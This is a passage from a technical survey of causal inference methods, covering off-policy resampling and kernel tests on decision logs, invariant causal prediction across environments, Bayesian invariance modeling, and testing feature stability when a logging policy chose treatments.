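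The last two results show why being able to choose the test is useful. But none of these experiments tested whether the reward depended on a feature. The closest evidence is the simulation of dormant independence in the previous section. The experiments also used an easy logging policy, with four equally likely actions. No weight exceeds 4 under that policy, so in the first experiment a rejection sampler would have kept about 7,500 records instead of 173.

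Thams and colleagues also compared resampling with weighting by using each to test whether a variable has mean zero after an intervention, with only 100 logged records. When the hypothesis was true, both methods rejected it about as often as intended. As the intervention moved further from the logged data, the true mean moved further from zero, which should have made the difference easier to detect. But plain weighting lost power because a few records had nearly all the weight. Resampling reached a power close to 1, and so did a version of weighting that capped the ten largest weights.

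### Kernel tests that use the whole log

Later work avoids small draws by using averages to compare two distributions. A kernel can represent each reward as a long, possibly infinite list of numbers. With a suitable kernel, two reward distributions are the same exactly when their average lists are the same. These are averages over single records, so importance weights can estimate them.

*Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) gave a kernel estimate of the reward distribution under a policy that nobody had run. Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, extended this to a test of whether two such policies would give the same reward distribution. Their estimate starts from a model of the reward given the features and the action, and uses the weights to correct the model's errors. It is "doubly robust" because it converges to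 the right answer if either the reward model or the estimated action probabilities are correct. To get a p-value, they split the log in half and check whether the estimated difference between the policies points the same way in both halves. If the two distributions are the same, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples.

That approximation requires the error of the reward model multiplied by the error of the action probabilities to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, so having one correct model is not enough. The condition holds if each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), which is a much weaker requirement on the action probabilities than the one in the resampling theorem. The method also requires every action to have a probability above some fixed minimum.

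In simulations with continuous treatments and estimated action probabilities, the test rejected true null hypotheses at about the intended rate. Zenati and colleagues also found that it had more power than both a kernel test that used only weights and a test of means, whether the policies differed in mean reward, only in the shape of the reward distribution, or in both.

The kernel test was not compared with resampling, so we don't know how much power resampling loses in these settings by drawing small samples. The two methods also have somewhat different uses. The kernel test compares the rewards of two policies. An analyst who wants to know whether the reward depends on a feature under one policy needs an independence test, and resampling works with any existing one.

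### Logs from algorithms that keep learning

Both the resampling theorem and the doubly robust test assume independent records from one fixed logging policy. Many logs come from algorithms that change their policy as rewards arrive, which makes later records depend on earlier ones.

*Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) shows how this can invalidate a test even when the log contains the exact action probabilities. In the paper's example, two actions are equally good. The algorithm picks between them at random for 15 rounds, then 99.9% of the time chooses whichever looks better. Luck in the first rounds therefore decides which action gets nearly all the remaining data. In 500 simulated logs of 700 rounds each, the statistic from a kernel test designed for independent records had a visibly different distribution from the one used to calculate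 its p-values.

The remedy splits the log by time. The test uses the first part to find the kind of difference to look for. In the second part, it divides each record's contribution by an estimate of that contribution's standard deviation, based only on earlier records, so that the contributions have a similar spread even as the policy changes. The probability of each action may fall towards zero over time, as long as it falls slowly.

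In one set of simulations, Zenati and colleagues used the features of 908 cases from an infant health study and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Their test detected the difference between two actions in all 200 runs, whether the actions differed in mean outcome or only in the shape of the outcome distribution. Two earlier methods that compare means in adaptive data also detected every difference in means, but they rejected the null hypothesis in only 5% to 9% of runs when the means were equal and the shapes differed. The new test compares two actions, so it doesn't directly cover general test policies or independence between a feature and the reward.

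Other problems arise if the algorithm never settles on a policy. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that this can happen with LinUCB, a popular algorithm that fits a linear model of the reward and favours actions whose estimated reward is high or uncertain. If the true reward isn't linear, LinUCB's choices for a given set of features may keep changing however long it runs, and standard confidence intervals can then fail. Guo and Xu recommend algorithms whose action probabilities change smoothly with the estimates, and prove that a broad class of them settles. For logs from such algorithms, they give a weighted estimator whose confidence intervals are valid even if the reward model is wrong.

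The simplest way around the problem is to resample from a stretch of the log in which the policy did not change. If an algorithm updates its policy once a week and the cases don't affect one another, the records from one week are independent given that week's policy, and the theorem applies to them. The square-root limit then depends on the number of records in that week.

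## Testing which features predict stably across environments

An analyst needs data from several environments to test whether a feature's relation to an outcome holds in more than one. Peters and colleagues developed a method for such data called invariant causal prediction. It concerns only prediction, and nobody chooses actions, so no policy can create or hide a dependence. The features can be any recorded variables other than the outcome, including effects of the outcome.

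A set of features is invariant here if the outcome, given those features, has the same distribution in every environment. The method has two steps:

1. Test every set of features for invariance, including the empty set.
2. Output the features that belong to every set that passed. If no set passed, output nothing.

### A cause and an effect

Let P be a cause of the outcome Y, and let C be an effect of Y:

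- P has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.
- Y = P + noise.
- C = Y + noise.

All variables are normal with mean 0, and both noises are independent with variance 1. There are four sets to test:

| Features | Y given the features, environment 1 | Y given the features, environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 5 | No |
| C | mean 2C/3, variance 2/3 | mean 5C/6, variance 5/6 | No |
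| P | mean P, variance 1 | mean P, variance 1 | Yes |
| P and C | mean (P + C)/2, variance 1/2 | mean (P + C)/2, variance 1/2 | Yes |

The slope of Y on C rises from 2/3 to 5/6 because C predicts Y better where Y varies more. The slope on P is 1 in both environments. The sets {P} and {P, C} pass, and the only feature they share is P, so the output is {P}.

The set {P, C} is invariant even though C is not a cause of Y. The environments differ only in the variance of P, so how Y depends on P and how C depends on Y stay the same. In a third environment where the noise in C had variance 4, the best prediction from both features would change from 0.5P + 0.5C to 0.8P + 0.2C, and {P, C} would no longer be invariant. The reliability of an invariant set therefore depends on the range of environments in the data.

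### Why the output contains only direct causes

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that no environment acts directly on the outcome. An environment may change the features in any way, including how they affect one another. But the outcome must depend on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, with noise that has the same distribution and is independent of those causes. The set of direct causes is then invariant.

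Suppose each test has level α. The set of direct causes is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When it is accepted, a feature that isn't a direct cause can't belong to every accepted set. So with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only direct causes.

The argument uses only the test of the set of direct causes, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, even with thousands of sets. Mistakes in the other tests can add features to the output or remove them, but as long as the set of direct causes passes, any feature they add is a direct cause.

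The method assumes that no environment acts directly on the outcome. A hospital that started to record recovery by a stricter standard would break this assumption. Peters and colleagues show that, under faithfulness, no set is then invariant. With enough data, every set fails the test, and the method returns no features rather than wrong ones. If the analyst believes that at most a few environments break the assumption, a set can also count as invariant if it passes with that many environments left out.

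### How to test a set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models with normal noise. For each environment, the prediction test fits a regression to the data from all the others and checks whether its errors in the left-out environment are larger than chance would explain. The residual test is faster, but only approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. It fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the errors between each environment and the rest.

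Comparing slopes alone would not be enough. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome has variance 1 and affects a feature, which equals c times the outcome plus noise with variance 1, where c is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of the outcome on this feature is 0.4 in both environments, but the unexplained variance is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

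The choice of test affects power. Suppose the example has 100 records from each environment. A regression on {C} fitted in the first environment has an error variance of 2/3 there and 1 in the second. The prediction test would detect this difference roughly half the time. The residual test uses a single slope of 7/9, which gives error variances of about 0.70 and 0.85, and it would detect that difference less than a fifth of the time. If {C} passes, the accepted sets are {P}, {C} and {P, C}. They have no feature in common, so the output is empty, and the analyst misses P but doesn't mistake C for a cause.

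Misspecified models are more dangerous. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) give an example in which a linear test identifies a false cause. The environment shifts X1, and the outcome is X1 + 0.5X1² plus noise. A second feature, X2, is an effect of the outcome, and its formula reduces to X1² plus the outcome's noise and noise of its own. The outcome is then linear in X1 and X2, with independent errors, but not linear in X1 alone. With unlimited data, a linear test accepts only {X1, X2}, so the output wrongly includes X2 as a cause.

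A more flexible test avoids this error but still needs assumptions. No useful test of conditional independence keeps its false positive rate at the chosen level for all distributions, so each one has to assume that the outcome depends on the features in some reasonably simple way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches in simulations. One of the most robust fits a nonlinear model to all the data and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment. All six had trouble reaching high power when the outcome had more than two direct causes.

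Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee on simulated linear models in 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Their method included a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as intended. Every other method they tried had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But the guarantee reduced the number of causes their method found. It was best at finding the exact set of causes in 23 of the settings, while LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise, was best in 54.

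### Deleting genes in yeast

Peters and colleagues also tested the method on data where experiments could check its output. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. Peters and colleagues treated each gene in turn as the outcome and used the method to look for other genes that affect it.

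The researchers split the deletion strains into three parts. To decide whether gene A affects gene B, they used only the two parts that did not include the deletion of A. They also left out the deletion of B, because it would act directly on the outcome. They counted a prediction as correct if B's activity in the strain without A fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. A random guess would be correct 9.2% of the time.

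Testing every subset of 6,169 genes is impossible, so the researchers first used an algorithm to pick ten candidates for each outcome, then tested only sets of up to three. They kept only results with a single cause. To guard against a wrong model, they discarded an outcome if even its best-fitting set had a p-value below 0.1.

Of the eight pairs from the residual test that could be checked against the deletion data, six were correct. If guesses were independent, random guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Four other methods each got one or two of their top eight pairs right.

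The result is strong evidence that the method found real effects, but the deletions don't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, and eight pairs is very few for more than 6,000 outcomes. If every assumption had held, the probability of even one false pair would have been about 1%. Two of the eight failed the check, so either some assumptions were wrong or the check was, since it relied on a single strain for each pair. The results also depended on the safeguard. When the researchers lowered its cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01, the residual test gave 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct.

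### Correlated features and defining sets

When two features are strongly correlated, either can often replace the other in an invariant set. One invariant set may then contain the first feature and another the second, so neither feature is in every set.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues ran into this when they looked for causes of national fertility rates in United Nations data. They had nine features for each country and year, and the continents served as environments. Three sets passed at level 0.1:

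- mortality of children under five
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No feature is in all three sets, so the output was empty. But every set contains a measure of child mortality. To make use of this, Heinze-Deml and colleagues also report defining sets. A defining set shares at least one feature with every accepted set, and no smaller part of it does. Here, infant mortality and under-five mortality together form one.

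The test accepts the set of direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, every defining set contains at least one direct cause. So if the assumptions hold, infant mortality, under-five mortality or both affect fertility, but we can't determine which from the data.

Defining sets only partly solve the problem, because they can be numerous and hard to interpret. Six of the seven in the fertility data each combined under-five mortality with two economic or social features, such as imports and education spending.

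The accepted models can still be useful for prediction when the output is empty. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. For each country, they combined the intervals from all accepted models. Intervals meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time did so 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a random forest that used all nine features. The difference is partly because combining several models gives wider intervals.

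### Hidden variables

The fertility data lack some plausible causes, such as the spread of new ideas about family size. A hidden cause is harmless if it is independent of the recorded direct causes and has the same distribution in every environment, since it then acts like part of the noise.

A hidden variable that affects both the outcome and one of its recorded causes is a bigger problem. Suppose the environment changes X1, X1 affects X2, and X2 affects the outcome, while a hidden variable affects both X2 and the outcome. X2 is the only recorded direct cause, but it is also a collider on this path:

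*environment → X1 → X2 ← hidden variable → outcome*

Conditioning on X2 alone opens the path, so {X2} is not invariant. The sets {X1} and {X1, X2} are invariant because conditioning on X1 blocks the path. The output is therefore {X1}, an indirect cause of the outcome.

Peters and colleagues prove that if faithfulness holds and the tests make no mistakes, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, never its effects. In many cases with hidden variables, no set is invariant, so the output is empty. Both points assume that the tests suit the data, so they don't cover errors like the one in the nonlinear example.

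### Too few environments, or too similar

With data from a single environment, every set of features is trivially invariant, including the empty set, so the method always returns the empty set. Adding environments can only reduce the number of invariant sets, so the method can identify more causes.

The test can identify P only if at least one environment changes P or something that affects P. If the environments differed only in the noise of the effect C, the outcome would have the same distribution in all of them, so the empty set would pass and the test would not detect P.

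Peters and colleagues work out which changes are sufficient to identify every direct cause in linear models with normal noise. It is sufficient to have, for each feature, an environment that changes only that feature. Changing a single direct cause is also sufficient if all the other direct causes affect it, except when the coefficients take coincidental values.

Analysts who have only one dataset can split it into environments, provided the split doesn't depend on the outcome or anything the outcome affects. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils, where the outcome was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived nearer to or farther from a four-year college than the median distance of 10 miles. The degree came later, so it couldn't have affected the distance. The method also assumes that distance doesn't directly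 affect whether a pupil earns a degree.

Of 8,192 possible sets of features, 1,565 passed the test. To estimate the effect of each feature, the researchers combined its confidence intervals from all of these sets. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had 90% intervals that excluded zero. Both effects are plausible, but no experiment could check them.

### Searching through the sets

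With p features there are 2^p sets, so 10 features give 1,024 and 30 give about a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if the sets accepted so far have no feature in common, because the output must then be empty. To get a non-empty output, the analyst has to finish the search.

The alternatives are to limit the size of the sets or to screen the features first, as in the yeast study. Screening is safe only if it keeps all the direct causes. It may drop some of them, because common screening methods select features that predict well, and effects often predict better than causes.

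Gu and colleagues studied a simplified problem with linear models and two environments, in which the analyst knows the exact variances and covariances. They proved that even here it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a set of features whose regression coefficients are the same in both environments and not all zero. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

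The proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a search for an invariant set. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes at least one condition true in every clause. There are seven ways to satisfy a clause, so Gu and colleagues create seven features for each clause, plus one extra for the whole puzzle. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1. In the second, they choose the covariances so that the coefficients stay at 1 only for sets that contain the extra feature and exactly one feature per clause, with no two features contradicting each other. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to one solution of the puzzle, and an algorithm that could quickly tell whether such a set exists could also quickly solve 3SAT.

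More data would not help, since the problem assumes the exact covariances are known. The problem remains hard even if there is at most one such set, and approximating its coefficients well is hard too. But this result describes the worst case, and real data may be much easier. For example, if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, each is invariant on its own, and the analyst can test features one at a time.

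Gu and colleagues build on such easier cases with a regression that penalizes each feature according to how much predictions vary across environments. To set each feature's penalty, the method searches the sets of up to k features that include that feature and uses the most stable set. A small k keeps the search short. With a strong enough penalty, the method recovers the stable model if every feature in that model belongs to some invariant set of at most k features. A weaker penalty keeps some of the less stable features, which can improve predictions in new environments that resemble the old ones.

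The method's aim differs slightly from that of invariant causal prediction. In the example with P and C, it would keep both features if k were 2, because {P, C} is invariant. Keeping both gives better predictions as long as no new environment changes how Y affects C.

Gu and colleagues applied the method, with k = 2, to the daily returns of two property companies. The features were the same-day returns of the other companies in the S&P 100 and the previous day's returns of all of them, so an investor could not have used the model to forecast returns. They trained the model on two periods of 100 days and tested it on four later periods. In the worst test period, it explained on average 13% of the variance for one company and 5% for the other. The best of four competing methods explained 5% for the first company, and all four did worse than a constant prediction for the second.

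### Bayesian invariant prediction

Empty outputs often result from the second step of invariant causal prediction, which keeps a feature only if it is in every accepted set. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces this rule with a probability for each set.

For a given set of features, the method fits one model of the outcome to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment. It then divides the probability of the recorded outcomes under the pooled model by their probability under the separate models. If the set is invariant, the pooled model fits almost as well as the separate ones, and the ratio stays close to 1. Otherwise the ratio shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The method multiplies each set's ratio by the set's prior probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the posterior probability of each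 set. An analyst can then add the probabilities of all the sets that contain a particular feature.

If exactly one set is invariant and the models are right, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the numbers of records and environments grow, and does so faster when the environments differ more. If several sets are invariant, the probability is spread over them. In the example, {P} and {P, C} would share nearly all of it. Since P is in both sets, its probability would be close to 1, while C's would be lower.

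Calculating the exact posterior still requires going through every set. For large problems, Wu and colleagues use an approximation that gives each feature its own probability of inclusion and adjusts these probabilities step by step. It needs no screening, but because it treats each feature's inclusion as independent of the others, it can't represent a case where exactly one of two correlated features belongs in the set.

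In simulations with 10 features, most methods found the exact invariant set nearly every time once there were 20 environments. With only a few environments, invariant causal prediction usually selected no features. With 450 features and up to 40 environments, the approximation's success rate rose towards 100%. The other invariance methods' success rates stayed near zero, mainly because the screening they relied on had discarded some of the right features.

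Wu and colleagues also reanalysed the yeast experiment, using a newer version of the data with 262 ordinary samples. The approximation considered all 6,169 possible features for each gene. With a cut-off of 0.5 for the probability of inclusion, it made 371 correct predictions, compared with 67 for invariant causal prediction after screening. It also had the highest share of correct predictions of any method tested, counting only predictions that the deletions could check.

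The method makes more discoveries but has weaker guarantees. The theory covers the exact posterior as the amount of data grows, not the approximation. Unlike invariant causal prediction, it doesn't limit the rate of false discoveries in a finite sample. The experiments used only linear models with normal noise. The yeast data have just two environments, so more than one set of features may be invariant. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason the approximation still missed many real effects.

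## Testing stability when a logging policy chose the actions

Invariant causal prediction does not adjust for how the actions in the data were chosen. In a log of decisions, the relation between a feature and the reward also depends on the policy that chose the actions, so a stable feature can fail the test because of how doctors used another feature to choose treatments. Saengkyongam and colleagues solve this by combining the two kinds of test. They resample the log from each environment to mimic a policy that uses only the features being tested, then check whether the reward has the same relation to those features in every environment.

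### Invariant sets for decisions

A set of features is invariant if, under any policy that uses only features in the set, the reward given those features has the same distribution in every environment. We can check this in the causal graph by deleting the arrows into the action from all features outside the set. The set is invariant if it blocks every remaining path between the environment and the reward.

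In the running example, {X2} is invariant because removing the arrow from X1 to the action leaves only the path through U, which the collider X1 blocks. Conditioning on X1 opens this path, so {X1} and {X1, X2} are not invariant. The empty set is also invariant, because X2 and U have the same distribution in every environment. In the original version of the example, the mean of X2 also differs between environments, so {X2} is the only invariant set.

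If the environments directly change a feature that shares a hidden cause with the reward, neither that feature nor anything it affects can belong to an invariant set. A hidden common cause alone does not exclude a feature. If g were the same in every hospital, X1 could be in an invariant set even though U affects both X1 and the reward.

If there are no hidden variables, the set of all features is invariant. But some problems have no invariant set. For example, if an unrecorded gene affects the reward and is more common at some hospitals than others, no set of logged features can block the path from the hospital through the gene to the reward. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, argue that invariance of the whole distribution may be too strong an assumption in practice, and propose a weaker condition.

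### Why a stable feature can look unstable

Suppose the logging policy in the running example takes action 0 with probability 0.9 when X1 is positive and 0.1 otherwise. This policy tends to choose well where g = 1 and badly where g = −1, because the correlation between X1 and U has opposite signs in the two environments.

The reward is X2 + U under action 0 and −(X2 + U) under action 1, plus noise. The two actions are equally common for every value of X2, so the X2 terms cancel when we take the mean reward given X2. That leaves 0.8 times the mean of U · sign(X1), which is 1/√π, or about 0.56, where g = 1 and about −0.56 where g = −1. The mean reward given X2 is therefore about 0.45 where g = 1 and −0.45 where g = −1.

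| Mean reward given X2 = x | g = 1 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log, all patients | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Log, patients on action 0 | x + 0.45 | x − 0.45 |
| Coin flip, all patients | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, patients on action 0 | x | x |

The gap in the log arises because the environment shifts X1, X1 drives the action, and the action drives the reward. X2 does not contribute to the gap, but an ordinary invariance test applied to the log would reject {X2}. With about 55 patients from each environment, a standard comparison of the two means would reject it roughly 80% of the time.

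The gap remains among patients given the same action (second row), because the action is a descendant of the collider X1 and conditioning on it reopens the path through U. When a coin flip chooses the action, the gap disappears both overall and within each action.

If the logging policy used only features in the set being tested, the analyst can test that set on the original log without resampling. In the warfarin log, for example, the policy used only body mass index, so sets that include it need no resampling.

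### The off-policy invariance test

To test a set, the analyst first picks a test policy that uses only features in the set. The test then has four steps:

1. Compute the importance weight of each record.
2. In each environment separately, use the weights to draw a smaller sample of distinct records.
3. Pool the samples and fit a regression of the reward on the features in the set.
4. Split the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted rewards) by environment, and test whether they have the same distribution in each.

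Any regression method works, including a neural network. For the last step, Saengkyongam and colleagues mostly use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals together and checks whether those from some environments tend to rank higher than those from others. They choose the size of each sample with the goodness-of-fit rule that Thams and colleagues proposed.

If the test policy is a coin flip, the weights in the running example are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for records in which the logging policy took its preferred action and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rest. After weighting, both actions are equally common whether a patient's X1 is positive or negative. The environment can still shift X1, but X1 no longer affects the action, and the mean reward given X2 becomes 0 in both environments.

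If the invariance test has the right asymptotic level on real data from the test policy, it also has that level on the resampled data, provided that the earlier conditions on the weights and the size of the draw hold in every environment. The proof randomly groups records, one from each environment, and treats each group as a single record whose weight is the product of its members' weights, so the theorem for a single log applies. Hospitals may have used different logging policies, as long as each record's weight is computed with the policy that chose its action.

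The analyst could also remove the logging policy's influence by modeling the reward given all features and the action, then averaging the predictions over the features outside the set. In the running example, the mean reward of action 0 given both features is X2 + X1/2 where g = 1 and X2 − X1/2 where g = −1. Averaging over X1, whose mean is 0, gives X2 for both values of g. With unlimited data, this adjustment and reweighting give the same answer. Saengkyongam and colleagues chose reweighting because the resampled data work with any invariance test, whereas it isn't obvious how to build a valid test from the adjustment formula.

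### One test policy for each set

The definition of an invariant set covers every policy that uses only features in the set, and there are infinitely many such policies. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, testing one of them is enough.

The first assumption is a form of faithfulness. It requires that if the distribution of the reward given the set is the same in every environment under some allowed policy, then the set blocks every path between environment and reward in the graph. This rules out a match by coincidence. Whether the set blocks a path depends only on which arrows exist, not on the probabilities with which the policy picks actions, so the relation is also the same across environments under every other allowed policy.

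The second assumption is that any invariance in the observed environments holds in all environments. This fails if the observed environments are too similar. If the log came only from two hospitals with g = 1, the set {X1, X2} would pass the test with any amount of data, and the analyst could not tell from the log that it would fail at a third hospital with g = −1.

### Choosing the test policy

In theory, any allowed test policy gives the same answer, but in a finite sample some make instability much easier to detect. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a test policy.

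The simpler option is to run a separate test for each action, with a test policy that always takes that action. The analyst then applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. With three doses and an overall level of 0.05, each test uses a level of about 0.017. However, each test can use only the records with its own action. In the running example, the mean squared weight is about 5.6 for "always action 0", compared with 2.8 for a coin flip, and rejection sampling would keep 10% of the records instead of 20%.

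The other approach is to search for the test policy that gives the most power. Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of the features in the set, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the expected p-value. At each step, it draws a resample, computes the p-value, and changes the policy so that resamples with high p-values become less likely.

If a set is invariant, its p-values are uniformly distributed under every allowed policy, so no policy can make them reliably small. But a search over policies can find one that gives a small p-value by chance in one log. To prevent these false rejections, the analyst runs the search on half of the data and the final test on the other half.

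### Two ways to miss instability

The set {X1} is not invariant, yet some reasonable choices of policy and test would never reject it.

The first problem is that the effects of different actions can cancel. Given X1 = x, the mean reward where g = 1 is x/2 under action 0 and −x/2 under action 1. Where g = −1, these means are swapped. The logging policy chooses the action by a fair coin flip, so the reward given X1 has the same distribution in both environments, and no test of that distribution can tell the environments apart.

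This exact cancellation violates the faithfulness assumption, and it happens only because U has equal and opposite effects under the two actions. If U's effect were twice as large under action 1, the mean rewards under a coin flip would be −x/4 and x/4. A test could detect that difference, but it is only half as large as the difference under "always action 0". Testing each action separately avoids such cancellation.

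The second problem is that comparing residuals can miss an instability. Under "always action 0", the slope of the reward on X1 is 1/2 in one environment and −1/2 in the other. With equal numbers of records from each, the pooled regression has a slope of 0, so the residuals equal the rewards, which are normal with mean 0 and variance 3 in both environments. Neither the Kruskal–Wallis test nor a test that compares the whole distribution of the residuals would detect the instability.

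An analyst can fix this by comparing the slopes with a Chow test, which checks whether separate regressions for each environment fit better than a single one. In this example, about 20 resampled records from each environment would be enough to detect the difference in slopes with 80% power. But comparing slopes can miss a change in the unexplained variance, so the analyst should also check the residuals.

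A different test policy can also solve the problem. Policies for testing {X1} may use X1, so one option is to take action 0 when X1 is positive and action 1 otherwise. This policy chooses well where g = 1 and badly where g = −1, so the mean rewards are 0.56 and −0.56, and the residuals have different means. The logging policy took the same action as this policy in 90% of cases, so rejection sampling would keep 90% of the records.

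| Test policy for {X1} | Best-fitting line, g = 1 | Best-fitting line, g = −1 | Residuals from the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | Same distribution |
| Always action 0 | X1/2 | −X1/2 | Same distribution |
| Action 0 if X1 is positive, otherwise action 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | Means of 0.56 and −0.56 |

A search for the most powerful policy could find a policy close to the last one, but testing each action separately could not, because the test policies in that approach never use the features.

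### Simulated logs

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the test on simulated logs from a model like the running example, with three actions. The effects of X2 and U on the reward under each action were random numbers that stayed fixed throughout. The environments differed in g and in the mean of X2, so {X2} was the only invariant set. The logging policy used both features and was more likely to choose actions for which a regression on earlier data predicted a high reward.

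The researchers tested all four sets with two environments and with six, on logs of 1,000 to 81,000 records, with 500 repetitions for each size. The test accepted {X2} at a high rate throughout, but accepted the other three sets less often as the logs grew. For the same total number of records, the test had more power with six environments than with two, even though each environment had only a third as many records. So an analyst who can choose where to collect a fixed number of records may do better to spread them over more hospitals.

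The test ran at level 0.05, but in one of the two settings it accepted {X2} more than 95% of the time. This happened because the test has to estimate the regression. The mean of X2 differs between environments, so a fitted line can absorb some of the chance differences between them. With the true expected reward instead of an estimate, the test had the intended error rate.

These were favourable conditions, since the rewards were linear in the features, the action probabilities were known, and every action had a positive probability.

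### Finding causes of the reward

The accepted sets can also help identify causes. As in invariant causal prediction, the analyst tests every set and keeps the features that belong to all accepted sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, if an invariant set exists, the kept features are all causal ancestors of the reward with probability at least 1 − α in large samples, where α is the level of each test. A causal ancestor is a variable that affects the reward directly or through other variables.

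The proof relies on the fact that an invariant set stays invariant after we remove every feature that is not an ancestor of the reward. So some invariant set contains only ancestors, and the rest of the argument is the same as for invariant causal prediction.

The formal definition of an ancestor in *Invariant Policy Learning* includes causal paths that run through the action. That would make the guarantee trivial, because the graph has an arrow from every feature to the action, so every feature would be an ancestor of the reward. But the proof also works without those paths, and the guarantee then covers features that affect the reward in some way other than through the action.

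In the running example, the empty set and {X2} are both invariant, so the output is empty even though X2 affects the reward. If the mean of X2 differed between environments, {X2} would be the only invariant set and the output would be {X2}.

The researchers applied the method to the warfarin records, using the ten features that best predicted the optimal dose. At level 0.05 the output was empty, but they found one defining set, consisting of the patient's race and VKORC1, a gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is a causal ancestor of the reward.

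VKORC1 is a plausible cause, but the result is weak evidence that it is one. The researchers used race to form the environments, so any difference in dosing needs between environments is likely to be related to race. We would therefore expect a set of features to pass the test only if it includes race or a gene whose variants differ in frequency between racial groups. Race could also stand in for genes missing from the records.

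### Making a second environment from a known rule

Thams and colleagues show that an analyst with data from only one environment can create an artificial second one by resampling, if the analyst knows the rule that generated one of the variables. In a log of decisions, that rule can be the logging policy, which chose the actions.

The analyst resamples the log to look as if a different policy had chosen the actions, and treats the original and resampled data as two environments. The analyst then applies invariant causal prediction, with the action among the candidate causes. Changing the policy does not change how the outcome depends on its direct causes, so the method's usual guarantee holds if every relevant variable is recorded.

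Thams and colleagues tested this on simulated data, which we can describe in terms of dosing. V and W are two patient features, and every noise term is standard normal:

- dose = V + W + 2 × noise
- outcome = dose + V + 0.3 × noise
- later measurement = −outcome + dose + V + 0.7 × noise

The direct causes of the outcome are the dose and V. The analyst knows how the dose depends on V and W, and resamples the data to mimic a new dosing rule in which the effect of V on the dose has the opposite sign. The slope of the outcome on V alone is 2 in the original data but 0 under the new rule, so {V} fails the stability test. The slope on the dose alone falls from 1.17 to 0.83, so {dose} fails too. The set {V, dose} passes because the outcome is still the sum of the dose, V and the same noise.

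In each of 500 repetitions, the researchers drew 30 records from a log of 1,000 and used a Chow test to compare them with the full log. The method often found both causes, and in 4.2% of repetitions its output included a variable that was not a direct cause. Conditional independence tests on the original data could not have identified these causes.

The resampled data did not match the new rule exactly, because the log had no records in some regions where that rule would often place them. This made no visible difference to the error rate. The method only requires the rule for the dose to change in some way, so thirty records from the wrong distribution are not the problem they would normally be. Thams and colleagues suspect that an imperfect resample acts like a different new rule.

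The method finds nothing if the variable with the known rule has no effect on the outcome. In a second simulation, that variable was an indirect effect of the outcome. The outcome then had the same distribution under both rules, so the empty set was invariant and the output was always empty.

An artificial environment also can't replace data from another hospital. Suppose an analyst has only the log from the environment with g = 1 in the running example, and resamples it to mimic choosing actions by coin flip. Two sets are invariant, {X1, action} and {X1, X2, action}, so the output is X1 and the action. But X1 affects the reward only through the doctors' choice of action. It is in the output because the hidden variable U affects both X1 and the reward, which breaks the assumption that every relevant variable is recorded. In a hospital with g = −1, the relation between X1 and the reward of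 each action reverses. No change of policy in the first hospital could reveal this, because the reward there depends on X1 and the action in the same way under every policy.

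## From stable features to a policy for new environments

An analyst who knows which sets of features are invariant still has to choose a policy. Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case value, which is its expected reward in the environment where it does worst:

V(π) = the minimum, over all environments e, of the expected reward of policy π in e

The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value across all environments where it might be used, including those with no data. Finding it from data requires an assumption about how new environments resemble the old ones.

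### When pooling is enough

If the log contains every variable that affects the reward, patients with the same features respond to a dose in the same way in every hospital, so the best dose for them is the same everywhere. A policy that always picks this dose has the highest possible expected reward in each hospital, and therefore the highest worst-case value.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the analyst can find this policy by pooling the data, using all the features and ignoring which hospital each record came from, so invariance tests don't improve it. The result also holds when there are hidden variables, as long as the relation between the reward and the full set of recorded features is the same in every environment.

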